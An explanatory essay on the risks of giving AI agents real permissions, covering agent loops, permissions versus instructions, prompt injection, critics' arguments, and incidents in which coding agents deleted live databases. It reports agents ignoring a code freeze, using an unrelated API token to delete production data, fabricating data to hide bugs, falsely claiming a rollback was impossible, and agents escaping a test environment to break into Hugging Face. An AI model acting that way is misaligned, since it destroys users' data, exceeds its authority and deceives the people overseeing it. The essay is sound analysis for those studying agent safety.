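# Warnings about giving unreliable AI agents real permissions

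## What does it mean to give an AI agent real permissions?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing actions and carrying them out with software tools. A chatbot can explain how to remove old records from a customer database, but an agent with access to the database can remove them itself. Since late 2024, AI companies have sold agents that run commands, change data, send mail and make purchases on systems in everyday use. Critics say agents fail too unpredictably to be trusted with this access, and they cite mishaps, especially cases where coding agents deleted live company databases. Much of the argument concerns permissions, meaning what an agent's accounts, keys and settings technically allow it to do, regardless of its instructions.

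Lazzaro (2025) noted in *Some AI agent customers say reality doesn’t match the hype* that some sellers use "agent" to mean a fully autonomous system, while others mean a program that follows a set routine. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes the two in *Building effective agents*. In a workflow, the model fills in parts of a sequence of steps that a programmer has fixed in code, whereas in an agent the model chooses the next step itself. This matters for safety because a programmer can read through a workflow and list the kinds of action it could take, which is much harder with an agent. Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, and says users need some trust in the model's decisions.

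### How the loop works

The model only produces text. Software called the harness offers the model a set of tools, carries out its requests, passes back the results and keeps the run going. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this setup for Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. In its example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in README.md, the file that introduces a software project. The run goes roughly like this.

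1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of the tools on offer, a description of which files and networks the agent may use, the name of the current folder and, last, the user's request.
2. The model replies with a request to run a command, `cat README.md`, which prints the contents of the file.
3. The harness runs the command on the user's machine and adds the output to the prompt.
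4. With the file's text now in the prompt, the model requests an edit that inserts the diagram, and the harness makes the change on disk.
5. The model replies with an ordinary message to the effect that it has added a diagram. Since this reply asks for no tool, the harness ends the run and returns control to the user.

Fixing a bug takes more rounds. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes a run in which the agent reads several files, runs the existing tests, edits the code, tests again, fixes a problem found by a style checker and tests once more before saving the result. Bolin says a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

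The harness stops when the model makes no more tool calls, so the closing message ends the run whether or not it is accurate. The main product is the changed file, and the change has already happened by the time the message appears. Designers can add pauses for human feedback or cap the number of rounds, and Anthropic recommends extensive testing in a sandbox, which limits what the agent's commands can reach.

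### Where the power comes from

An agent can do more than produce text only because somebody has given it access. A coding agent gets most of its access through the shell, the program that runs typed commands. Without a sandbox, those commands run with the permissions of the developer's account, so if the developer can delete a folder or publish a new version of a website from that machine, the agent can too.

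A browser agent gets its permissions from logged-in sessions. When a person signs in to a website, the site stores a cookie, a small file that identifies them as the account holder on later visits. OpenAI explained in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) that cookies persist in the agent's browser according to each site's policy unless the user clears them. The agent can then read and click whatever the account holder could. Many shops keep a card on file, so an agent in a logged-in session may be able to spend money without ever handling a card number.

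Programs usually identify themselves to each other with an API token, a secret string that gives whoever holds it certain permissions on a service. A personal agent can hold many of these tokens. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, has a configuration file containing every credential it uses. The penetration tester Jamieson O'Reilly warned that anyone who can read this file can impersonate the owner (Krebs on Security, 2026).

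### An instruction is different from a permission

Software teams commonly keep two copies of a system: production, which customers use, and staging, which is for testing. Suppose a developer asks an agent to clear out old test records and adds "do not touch production", but the agent's API token works on both copies. The instruction becomes part of the prompt, and the model will follow it most of the time. But if the model uses the production address by mistake, the harness still sends the command. The production database then executes it because the token is valid and the database never receives the developer's instruction.

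With a token that works only on staging, the same mistaken command produces an access error. The harness adds the error to the prompt like any other result, and the customers' data is unaffected. This protection depends on the rest of the setup. For example, if the agent can read a file that contains a broader token, it could use that token instead.

The difference matters most for destructive actions, such as deleting a database, which are hard or impossible to undo. An agent can find and fix a typing error it introduced on the next round of the loop, but it can't restore a deleted table that nobody backed up.

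Codex uses instructions and permissions together. Before the user's request, the harness inserts a message that tells the model which folders it may write to, whether it has network access and when to ask before running a command. The sandbox does the enforcing, since the message is only text. Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies, so outside tools that the user connects must enforce their own limits. A developer could therefore run Codex in a tight sandbox and still give it full power to change production through a separate database tool.

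Instructions can also get lost in a long conversation. A model can take in only so much text at once, so Codex replaces a conversation with a condensed version once it passes a certain length. A warning from the first message then works only to the extent that the condensed version preserves it. The permissions granted by an access token stay the same regardless of the conversation.

An approval prompt asks a person to confirm an action before the agent carries it out. The prompt is a real barrier if the harness blocks every delete command until somebody clicks "yes", but it is closer to an instruction if the model has only learned to ask, because the model may fail to do so. ChatGPT agent has both kinds of safeguard. OpenAI wrote that it had trained the model to ask before taking actions with real-world consequences, such as a purchase. The product's links to services such as Gmail let the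 agent find and summarise information, but the user has to log in through the browser before the agent can act on those sites.

Under the security principle of least privilege, a user or program gets only the access its task needs. For the README job, that would be one folder. The rule is harder to apply to an open-ended assistant, since people often want an agent because they cannot list in advance what the work will require. OpenClaw conflicts with the rule because, as Krebs on Security observed, it is most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life.

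### Instructions from strangers

Besides misunderstanding its user, an agent can follow instructions from somebody else. Prompt injection is text in a web page, message or file that an agent reads and wrongly obeys as an instruction. This can happen because the harness adds whatever a tool returns to the same prompt that holds the user's request. Labels in the prompt help the model tell tool output from the user's request, but the model still has to get this right every time.

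OpenAI gave the example of a malicious prompt hidden in a web page. It could lead the agent to send private data to the attacker or take a harmful action on a site where the user is logged in. The company trained the agent to resist such prompts and added monitoring, but acknowledged that an agent's ability to act makes a successful attack more damaging. OpenClaw called prompt injection "an industry-wide unsolved problem" in its launch announcement.

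How much an attacker can gain from an agent depends on its permissions. Simon Willison, a programmer who helped create the Django web framework and writes about language models, describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Krebs on Security quotes his warning that an attacker can easily get an agent with this combination to hand over the data. An agent that reads email from strangers but can't send anything out is a much poorer target for that kind of theft, even if it follows every malicious instruction it reads.

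### The products that raised the question

Anthropic released computer use as a public beta on October 22, 2024, allowing its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look at a screen, move the cursor, click and type. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) called the feature "at times cumbersome and error-prone" and encouraged developers to begin with low-risk tasks. The caution was reasonable because the model scored only 14.9 percent from screenshots alone on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer work. Developers had to provide the computer (Willison, *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, 2024), so they also had to decide what it could access.

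OpenAI's Operator followed on January 23, 2025, for American subscribers to the $200-a-month ChatGPT plan. Willison's *Introducing Operator* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defining agents at the launch: "You give them a task and they go off and do it." The product was less independent than this definition suggests. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) explained that the agent worked in its own browser and asked the user to take over for passwords and card details. It was also meant to seek approval before submitting an order or sending an email, and OpenAI had trained it to decline banking transactions.

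Agents for programmers got wider powers sooner. Anthropic introduced Claude Code as a limited preview in February 2025 (ETCentric, *Anthropic Introduces a New Claude Hybrid Reasoning Model*, 2025). According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, it could edit files, run tests, use command-line tools and push code to GitHub, where many software projects keep their code. OpenAI launched Codex CLI that April. In *Designing agentic loops*, Willison (2025) saw a "genuine step change" in such tools because they run the code they write and correct the errors, and he called them "brute force tools" for finding solutions. The benefit is hard to separate from the danger, because an agent has to run commands to test its own work.

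On July 17, 2025, OpenAI merged Operator with its web research tool to make ChatGPT agent, which had a browser and a terminal for running commands. OpenAI acknowledged that the added tools and larger number of users raised the overall risk.

The developer Peter Steinberger began OpenClaw on his own as a weekend project in November 2025. It runs on the owner's machine with the owner's keys, takes messages through apps such as WhatsApp and can act without waiting for a request. Willison (2026) noted that in under three months it had collected 196,000 GitHub stars, which users give to bookmark projects they like. OpenAI had set most of the limits on Operator, but OpenClaw leaves that job to the owner, and not every owner does it. The technology editor James Wilson told Krebs on Security that he would not be comfortable using such an agent without a virtual machine, an isolated network and strict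 firewall rules, but he thought many people were simply starting it on their laptops.

Large companies have been more cautious. A November 2026 study by PYMNTS, a news and research firm that covers payments, found that 89 percent of large American companies used agentic AI, but only 20 percent would let agents complete tasks with approval or act independently. Adoption figures are lower when the question is stricter. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey for the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40 percent of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier.

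### Useful with supervision, unacceptable without it

A company can use agents heavily and refuse them permissions without contradicting itself, because an agent can be capable without being reliable. Capability is what an agent can do at least some of the time, and developers usually report it as an average success rate. Reliability is how consistently and predictably the agent performs, including when conditions change, and how severe its failures are.

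An agent that handles refund requests might get nine in ten right. If it drafts decisions for a clerk to check, then at 200 requests a day the clerk corrects about 20 drafts and may still save a good deal of time. If the same agent issues the refunds unattended, about 20 customers a day get the wrong result, and nobody knows which 20 until they complain. The success rate is the same in both cases, and it leaves out things the company would need to know, such as whether a typical failure costs two dollars or two thousand, and whether the failures cluster in one kind of request that staff could handle themselves.

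Lazzaro reported that in a March 2025 survey of more than 40 agent customers by the research firm CB Insights, nearly half named reliability as a problem, more than named any other. Programmers are also cautious about AI tools in general. In the 2026 Stack Overflow survey, which had about 30,900 responses, nearly half said they trust AI when they can verify its work, but only 6.6 percent said they trust it with important decisions, according to ITmedia's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」 Stack Overflow調査が映す“定番回帰”とAIとの距離感* (2026).

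## Who warns against giving agents real permissions, and why?

Critics of AI agents include a cognitive scientist, several computer scientists and the president of a messaging service. They disagree about what is wrong with agents and how to fix it, but most of their warnings draw on the same argument. They rarely spell it out step by step, so the version below is a reconstruction.

1. Agents make mistakes often enough to matter for the work people want to give them.
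2. That work takes many steps, and each step is another chance to go wrong.
3. Some of the steps are irreversible, such as sending an email or deleting a database that has no backup.
4. The agent often fails to notice its mistake, or reports success anyway.
5. People trust agents with this work regardless.
6. Therefore it is too early to let agents act on live systems without supervision.

The premises depend on each other. A coding assistant that keeps choosing bad variable names is only a nuisance, because the programmer can see the names and change them. So a defender of agents may need to refute only one premise for a given job.

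A low enough error rate would justify giving an agent real permissions. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, say that unattended, high-stakes work requires 99.9 to 99.999 percent accuracy. An agent that handles 200 refund requests a day would make a mistake about every five days at 99.9 percent and about every 500 days at 99.999 percent, and a shop could tolerate either rate.

The number of steps matters less if the agent finds and fixes its own errors along the way. Coding agents can often do this because a failed test exposes the error. Few office tasks come with a test. For example, an agent can't test an email before sending it.

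Backups, staging copies and spending limits make more actions reversible. They work well for databases, where a company can restore a deleted table, but badly for secrets, because a company can't undo a stranger reading a private message.

The fourth premise would fail if agents could reliably flag the decisions they were likely to get wrong. Suppose the refund agent gets 20 of its 200 daily decisions wrong, but all 20 are among 30 that it marked as doubtful. A clerk could check those 30 and let the other 170 through. Current agents are far from being this reliable. On one benchmark, Rabanser and colleagues found that most models' stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

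Some users trust agents despite their unreliability, but many others don't. Most large American companies in the PYMNTS study tightly restricted their agents, whereas many OpenClaw users gave theirs access to nearly everything. It is still worth warning the second group, but we can learn little from such a warning about how the typical company behaves.

### What the industry forecast for 2025

The critics were partly answering bold forecasts. *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud* (Marcus, 2025) quotes two, both from January 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the *Financial Times* that he expected AI to be able to do the work of a PhD student or an early-career professional that year.

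Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said agents would do everyday tasks such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, spoke of a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. A year later, Cal Newport concluded in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that none of this had happened. Programmers had capable agents, but other workers had nothing equivalent. In one of his examples, ChatGPT agent spent fourteen minutes failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

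Some of the doubt came from inside the industry. Newport quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who complained of "overpredictions" on the Dwarkesh Podcast and thought "the Decade of the Agent" was a more accurate label than the year of the agent. His disagreement was fairly mild and concerned timing, since he still expected agents to arrive.

I think Newport's verdict is fair for office work but too harsh for software, where opinion was already shifting when he wrote. Fowler, in *November Inflection*, traces the change to November 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. He quotes Simon Willison, who thought the models had crossed "an invisible capability line" and could now solve much harder coding problems. Adam Tornhill, a programmer for almost four decades, wrote his last lines of code by hand in late 2025 and has shipped code written by agents ever since.

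The warnings can still hold despite this. Tornhill directs his agents, so his work isn't an example of unsupervised use. Willison also wrote the "lethal trifecta" warning, and an agent can become a much better programmer while remaining vulnerable to that kind of attack.

### Gary Marcus and the case against language models

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who founded a machine learning company and sold it to Uber, thinks language models are the wrong foundation for agents. On January 1, 2025, he listed 25 predictions for the year in *Review of past predictions*. He predicted with "high confidence" that agents would be "endlessly hyped throughout 2025 but far from reliable", except possibly in very narrow uses.

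In another post from early that year, Marcus (2025) expected agents to eventually be worth trillions of dollars and do a huge share of human knowledge work, but probably not this decade outside narrow uses. His reason was that a reliable agent needs common sense, sound reasoning, a grasp of reality and some ability to infer what its user wants. He thought generative AI had failed on these points, and that nobody had a principled fix for hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up.

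In his August 2025 post describing agents as a dud, he explains how this leads to accidents. He says a language model mimics the words people use while completing tasks. This often produces the right action, but the model has "no concept of what it means to delete a database". Whether it makes a mistake like that depends on what it happens to imitate, and a long task gives it many chances to make one.

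The evidence in that post is uneven. Marcus cites a bookkeeping benchmark in which errors built up over time, though he admits that the testers ran it before ChatGPT agent came out. He also cites a large security exercise in which attacks on even the most secure system succeeded 1.45 percent of the time. The post's complaints from social media and one user's disappointed review show that some customers were unhappy, but not how many. None of this evidence isolates the cause he proposes, which is that agents lack understanding. An agent could also fail at bookkeeping because it has a poor harness and too little practice at the task, and its score would look the same.

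In his predictions for 2026, Marcus wrote that agents "didn't turn out to be reliable" and counted sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions as correct. He graded these predictions himself, and the one about agents is hard to prove wrong because he gave no figure for "far from reliable" and exempted narrow uses without saying whether they included programming. Still, he made it in the same month that Altman and Amodei made theirs, and he was closer to the truth about most office work in 2025.

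The success of coding agents is the hardest thing for Marcus to explain. By April 2026, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he was calling Claude Code that, but he argued that it supported his position. Its leaked source code included a 3,167-line component full of hand-written rules, with 486 branch points, which he described as classical symbolic AI. He concluded that Anthropic had built the kind of hybrid he had recommended for 25 years because a pure language model was too erratic.

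This reply has two problems. First, every agent consists of a language model and a harness of ordinary code, so if a rule-filled harness makes a system a hybrid, the agents he called a dud in 2025 were probably hybrids too. Second, Claude Code had been available since February 2025, but the jump that Fowler describes came in November with a new model. Anthropic was presumably improving the harness throughout, so the model and the harness may both have contributed, but it's difficult to attribute most of the jump to the rules.

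### From unreliable agents to dangerous ones

When OpenClaw became popular, Marcus compared it in *OpenClaw (a.k.a. Moltbot) is everywhere all at once* with AutoGPT, a 2023 program that got stuck in loops and tended to report tasks as complete when they weren't. He expected OpenClaw to make the same false reports, but said he was now more worried about security and privacy. The security researcher Nathan Hamiel told him that OpenClaw was "basically just AutoGPT with more access and worse consequences".

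A phone's operating system keeps apps apart, so a game can't read a banking app's files. Browsers keep websites apart in a similar way. OpenClaw acts as the user, who is allowed to move between apps and websites, so Hamiel argued that neither barrier applies to it.

Marcus was also alarmed by Moltbook, a social network where agents post messages and read each other's. Fortune (2026) explained that potentially millions of agents could pick up instructions hidden in a single malicious post. In a version of his essay for the magazine *UnHerd*, Marcus (2026) reported a researcher's finding that 2.6 percent of Moltbook's content consisted of attempted prompt injections. That figure does not measure damage, and the example he described only asked agents to upvote the post. He advised people who care about the security of their device or the privacy of their data not to use OpenClaw, and not to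 type a password on a friend's machine that runs it.

By the summer of 2026, Marcus was worried about agents that succeed. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a PBS interview with Brangham and Norris, broadcast on August 31, he said the systems were clearly "getting stronger and more powerful", partly because developers now run them in loops until they get a task right. He put much of the blame on OpenAI. One agent had written that it was using leaked tokens and that this was "arguably unauthorized", and he thought proper monitoring would have caught that.

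This changes the argument more than Marcus acknowledged. In the 2025 version, the danger is that an agent botches its task, and greater capability should gradually reduce that danger. The Hugging Face agents were dangerous because they were good at something nobody had authorised, and greater capability makes that worse. Marcus connects the two dangers by saying that agents don't understand an instruction such as "don't steal credentials". But a developer who rejects his theory of understanding can still accept his practical demands: working sandboxes, close monitoring, evolving industry standards, and criminal liability for companies that ignore them and cause harm.

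### Wait until somebody has measured reliability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton who wrote a book on exaggerated claims about AI, are friendlier to agents. With Stephan Rabanser and others, they have tried to work out what an agent should have to show before it runs unattended. They tested 14 models and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

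They start from what people mean by a reliable colleague, someone who gets the same job right each time, copes when conditions are poor, admits being unsure, and makes mistakes that others can fix. An average success rate doesn't measure any of these qualities.

Rabanser and colleagues call it augmentation when a person checks the agent's work, as the clerk did with the refund drafts, and automation when nobody does. An agent used for augmentation can be less reliable because the reviewer can catch its mistakes. Kahn (2026), in *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, quotes their paper's conclusion that an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time and fails unpredictably otherwise may be "a useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous system".

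Kahn's experience shows why the unpredictability is so irritating. An agent from Perplexity booked him a slot at his local recycling centre without trouble. When he asked it to look into flights for a business trip, it worked for 45 minutes and failed, which he could not have predicted from the recycling booking.

The researchers advise companies to set a reliability threshold that an agent must pass before it moves from the sandbox to production, much as regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. They also want companies to report incidents and to keep testing agents on their own data, because models and conditions change.

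The researchers acknowledge three ways they could be wrong. Their choice of measures involved judgement, although they fixed the list before running the experiments. High enough accuracy, meaning 99.9 percent or more, might make the other qualities unimportant. And although reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, its progress could still be fast in absolute terms, since a straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in about three years.

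They reject the straight line because they expect the step from 90 to 99 percent to be about as hard as the step from 99 to 99.9. Progress could still be fast. If each tenfold cut in failures took a year, an agent that is 90 percent reliable today would reach 99.9 percent in two years and 99.999 percent in four. If each cut took five years, the same agent would need ten and twenty years. Much of the disagreement with optimists is therefore about how long each cut takes, and 18 months of model releases is a short record for estimating that.

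I think the weakest part of the position is the allowance it makes for human review. That allowance depends on the reviewer catching the errors, which is plausible for a short email but much less so for a run with hundreds of tool calls. The researchers themselves call collaboration between people and agents "woefully under-theorized and under-measured". A company could classify its agent as an assistant because somebody clicks "approve", and later find that the person had stopped reading.

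### Meredith Whittaker and the danger of access

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, objects mainly to what agents can access, so her objection would still apply if they became much more accurate. She explained it in an interview with the journalist Kenneth Cukier at a UN conference in Geneva on July 8, 2025. The transcript is in Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks* (2025).

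Whittaker's example was an agent that books a restaurant and tells the user's friends. It needs the calendar to find a free evening, a browser to find the restaurant, a credit card for the booking, and the contact list and messages to coordinate with everybody. She concluded that it must have "pervasive access", and compared this to root access, the deepest level of permission on a computer. She told Cukier that she was using the term loosely and that not all agents technically have root access, but warnings about agents often repeat the comparison without this qualification.

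Signal's encryption protects a message on its way between two phones, but the phone has to decrypt the message to display it. An agent built into the operating system can then read it. Whittaker calls this breaking the "blood-brain barrier" between the operating system and the apps. According to Bloomberg's *AI Agents ‘Perilous’ for Secure Apps Such as Signal, Whittaker Says* (2026), she said at Davos in January 2026 that encryption no longer matters if an attacker can hijack the agent's context window, the text the model is currently working with.

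The friends in her example are affected too, because they sent their messages to a person and may not know that an agent is reading them. LeVasseur (2026) makes a related point in *AI Agent, AI Spy* about surveillance built into hardware, which covers everyone who uses the machine.

The agent in the restaurant example could work with less access. The calendar could show it only the hours when its user is free, a bank could issue a card number with a $50 limit, and the agent could draft the message to friends and leave the user to send it. Each change removes a danger but also makes the agent a little less convenient. Companies that sell a do-everything assistant therefore have a reason to ask for broad access, which is why Whittaker doesn't expect them to restrain themselves.

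Cukier asked whether she objected to the whole idea of agents or to how companies were building them. She called agents partly "a marketing play" to find a profitable use for an expensive technology, but said hers was "an implementation concern". To address it, she wanted app developers to be able to block agents from their apps, outside researchers to be able to inspect agent software, and builders to prove mathematically that critical components behave as specified before armies or governments rely on them.

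She and her Signal colleague Udbhav Tiwari developed the remedies in a talk on December 29, 2025. According to the summary in Chaos Computer Club's *AI Agent, AI Spy* (2025), they want operating system makers to let developers mark an app as sensitive, which would shut agents out by default. They also want users to decide app by app what an agent may see, companies to disclose in plain language what data the agent uses, and the law to protect researchers who look for flaws. Signal had been relying on workarounds, including a copy-protection feature.

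Whittaker had warned a month earlier that consumers and businesses were unprepared for the risks, according to *Signal’s president warns AI agents are an existential threat to secure messaging* (Nolan, 2025). Signal has since acted on its own, with an update to its iPhone and Android apps that tries to limit agents' access to private chats, according to *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* (Klosowski, November 2026). The limit is on by default, which matters because the privacy of a chat depends on the settings of everyone in it.

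### Taking agents off the market

Marcus (2026) made the most drastic demand in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, published on October 10, 2026, after *The New York Times* reported an incident involving Anthropic's agents. He argued that trouble at a second leading company showed that the current generation "simply cannot be trusted". He called on the American government to recall the agents temporarily, as it might recall a car with defective brakes, and dismissed the government's request for more disclosure as far too weak. He also quoted David Robinson, who had recently left an AI company and said its internal controls fell far short of those at a nuclear power station.

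A recall would protect customers who have given agents too much access. It would have done less about the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI was running those agents in its own tests and could have continued even with every product withdrawn from sale. Better sandboxes and monitoring, which Marcus had asked for in August, are better suited to that case.

The comparison with brakes also leaves out how the recall would end. A carmaker replaces the faulty part and an inspector can check the new one, but Marcus doesn't name a test an agent would have to pass. If he is right that language models can't support reliable agents, a temporary recall would last until somebody builds agents on a different foundation. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the recall could end for each kind of work as soon as an agent met the threshold for that work.

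## What happened when coding agents deleted live data?

In the two best-known cases of a coding agent deleting live data, the company hosting the data confirmed the deletion. In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a service for building and running apps from plain-language descriptions, wiped a database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin. In April 2026, a different agent wiped the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. There are also reports of several smaller losses, but the evidence for each is almost entirely one user's report.

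### Replit, July 2025

Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for people starting software companies. He was trying vibe coding, or telling an AI model what you want and letting it write the code. According to Gizmodo's *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, he began posting about the project on July 11 and hoped to have a working app within 30 days. He called the experience "more addictive than any video game I've ever played".

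The agent caused problems well before the deletion. Gizmodo reported that by the fourth day it was overwriting the app on its own to fix bugs. Lemkin also complained that it had made up data that hid bugs, according to Slashdot's *Replit Wiped Production Database, Faked Data to Cover Bugs, SaaStr Founder Says*. On day eight he found half-truths in an email the agent had written, but he still liked its writing and its response to his ideas, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*.

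Lemkin had also declared a freeze, a period in which nobody may change the code. *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, an account by his company, SaaStr, reports eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. The warnings did not change the agent's permissions, and the account adds that Replit's design made a true freeze impossible to enforce.

On day nine, some of the agent's database queries came back empty, and it ran commands that wiped the database. Lemkin announced the loss on X on July 18. SaaStr was still building the app, but Replit at the time used a single database for testing and live data, so the agent was experimenting on the real records. SaaStr admits it never imagined the two would share a database.

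The agent told Lemkin that the loss covered records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Nearly every retelling uses these figures from the agent's reply, although SaaStr has since repeated them in its own name. According to Fortune, the agent also wrote that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds". The app was nine days old, so the months can only refer to the time SaaStr had spent collecting the records.

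When Lemkin then asked about getting the data back, the agent claimed that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had "destroyed all database versions". This was false, and the rollback worked. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* (2025) pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described the feature and stated that it covered database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent was wrong about the rollback because it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups.

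Accounts differ on who restored the data. *Fortune* reported that Lemkin recovered it manually, but a *Fast Company* article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Either way, the false claim could have done more harm than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it and started over, he would have lost recoverable records. He told *Fortune* that he now knows to challenge such statements.

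Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this "unacceptable". He offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). TechSpot's *Vibe coding dream turns nightmare* reported that Replit promised an investigation. Within 72 hours, according to SaaStr, Masad announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollbacks and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that they would enforce a freeze.

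### PocketOS, April 2026

Rental businesses use PocketOS to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account of the company's data loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a long post on X. Crane wrote that the deletion had happened "yesterday afternoon". Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) dates the post to Saturday, April 25, so the deletion happened on Friday, April 24.

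The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane gives the following sequence.

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with the login details.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk, at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.
3. It searched for an API token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains.
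4. It sent a single `volumeDelete` command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. Railway's software carried out the command without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the production database, and the backups attached to it disappeared too. The deletion took nine seconds.

PocketOS had not supplied the token for this job, but the agent could read the file that held it, so its permissions were much wider than the task suggested. According to the agent's explanation, which Crane published, it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but such a guess would fit the sequence of events.

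In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine, that the token was valid for the whole account and that the deletion was immediate. Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", with no way to restrict it. Abdelwahab disagrees and lists narrower tokens, including one limited to a single project, but concedes that the process for creating a token made the broadest kind the easiest to get.

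The deletion harmed people who had never used a coding agent. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect their rental cars, but the firms had no record of these customers. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, which lacked newer bookings and sign-ups. Crane spent the day helping firms reconstruct reservations from emails, calendars and records from the payment processor Stripe. Stripe was still billing some newer customers whose PocketOS accounts no longer existed.

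Crane wrote in his post that after more than 30 hours, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. The 30-hour figure is often repeated, but its meaning has shifted. The incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes a "30-hour outage" in an AI-generated entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. Crane's customers were working again by the time he published the post, though with large gaps in their records.

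On April 27, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab says the customer has everything back. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. According to Abdelwahab, the agent's command also made the customer's backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Crane's first post was therefore a fair account of what he could see that weekend, but anyone who read only that post would believe PocketOS had permanently lost three months of data.

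Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours so customers could recover them, but its API deleted volumes immediately. The company knew this before the PocketOS case. After a customer lost a volume on April 13, a Railway employee explained in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API only after Crane's post. Its *Undoable deletes* (2026) gives an agent's deletion of a production database as the reason. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

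### Smaller losses

In July 2025, the same month as the Replit case, Anuraag Gupta lost files when he asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to move his coding experiments into a new folder. Gupta is a product lead at a cybersecurity company. In a post that Slashdot quotes via Mashable, he described himself as "a curious product manager", not a developer.

The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. On Windows, a command to move a file into a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead. If three files are moved one by one to a missing folder called "project", the first is renamed "project", the second replaces it, and the third replaces the second. Gupta's agent overwrote all but one file this way, according to the database's entry, *Google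 Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*. Attempts to undo the damage failed. Listing the folder's contents before moving anything would have exposed the mistake.

A year later, a much newer model made a different mistake about where it was working. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells a Reddit post by a developer who had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website. The developer let it run commands and fix problems with the database's structure and the site's content.

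The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a comparison command in the database tool Prisma. It can use a "shadow database", a scratch copy that Prisma empties and rebuilds. The agent entered the live database's address instead of the scratch copy's, so Prisma emptied all 22 live tables. Prisma then rebuilt the database's structure from outdated files. Two tables disappeared altogether because those files had never included them.

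The deletion removed users, reviews, 21 page configurations and nearly 130 entries about software tools. The agent stopped, checked the damage and told the developer it was responsible. Backups restored some of the data, and the developer could recover much of the rest from other sources, but the site still needed rebuilding.

An approval prompt might not have helped, because nothing in the name `prisma migrate diff` suggests deletion. To catch the problem, a person would have had to know what a shadow database is and notice the wrong address. A rule that blocked only commands containing "delete" or "drop" would also have let the command through.

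In the September 2026 case, a developer whom the agent addressed as Craig gave Claude Code eleven repair jobs on software for analysing stock-options data. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that he, too, told the agent to work on copies and leave the live files alone. Ten jobs went well. The last required it to clear out an old test copy and make a new one.

The old test copy held 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location on the same computer. These junctions pointed to the live files. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* reports that the agent wrote its own cleanup script, which was protected against following symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer, but not junctions. The script followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files along with the 7,332 it was meant to remove.

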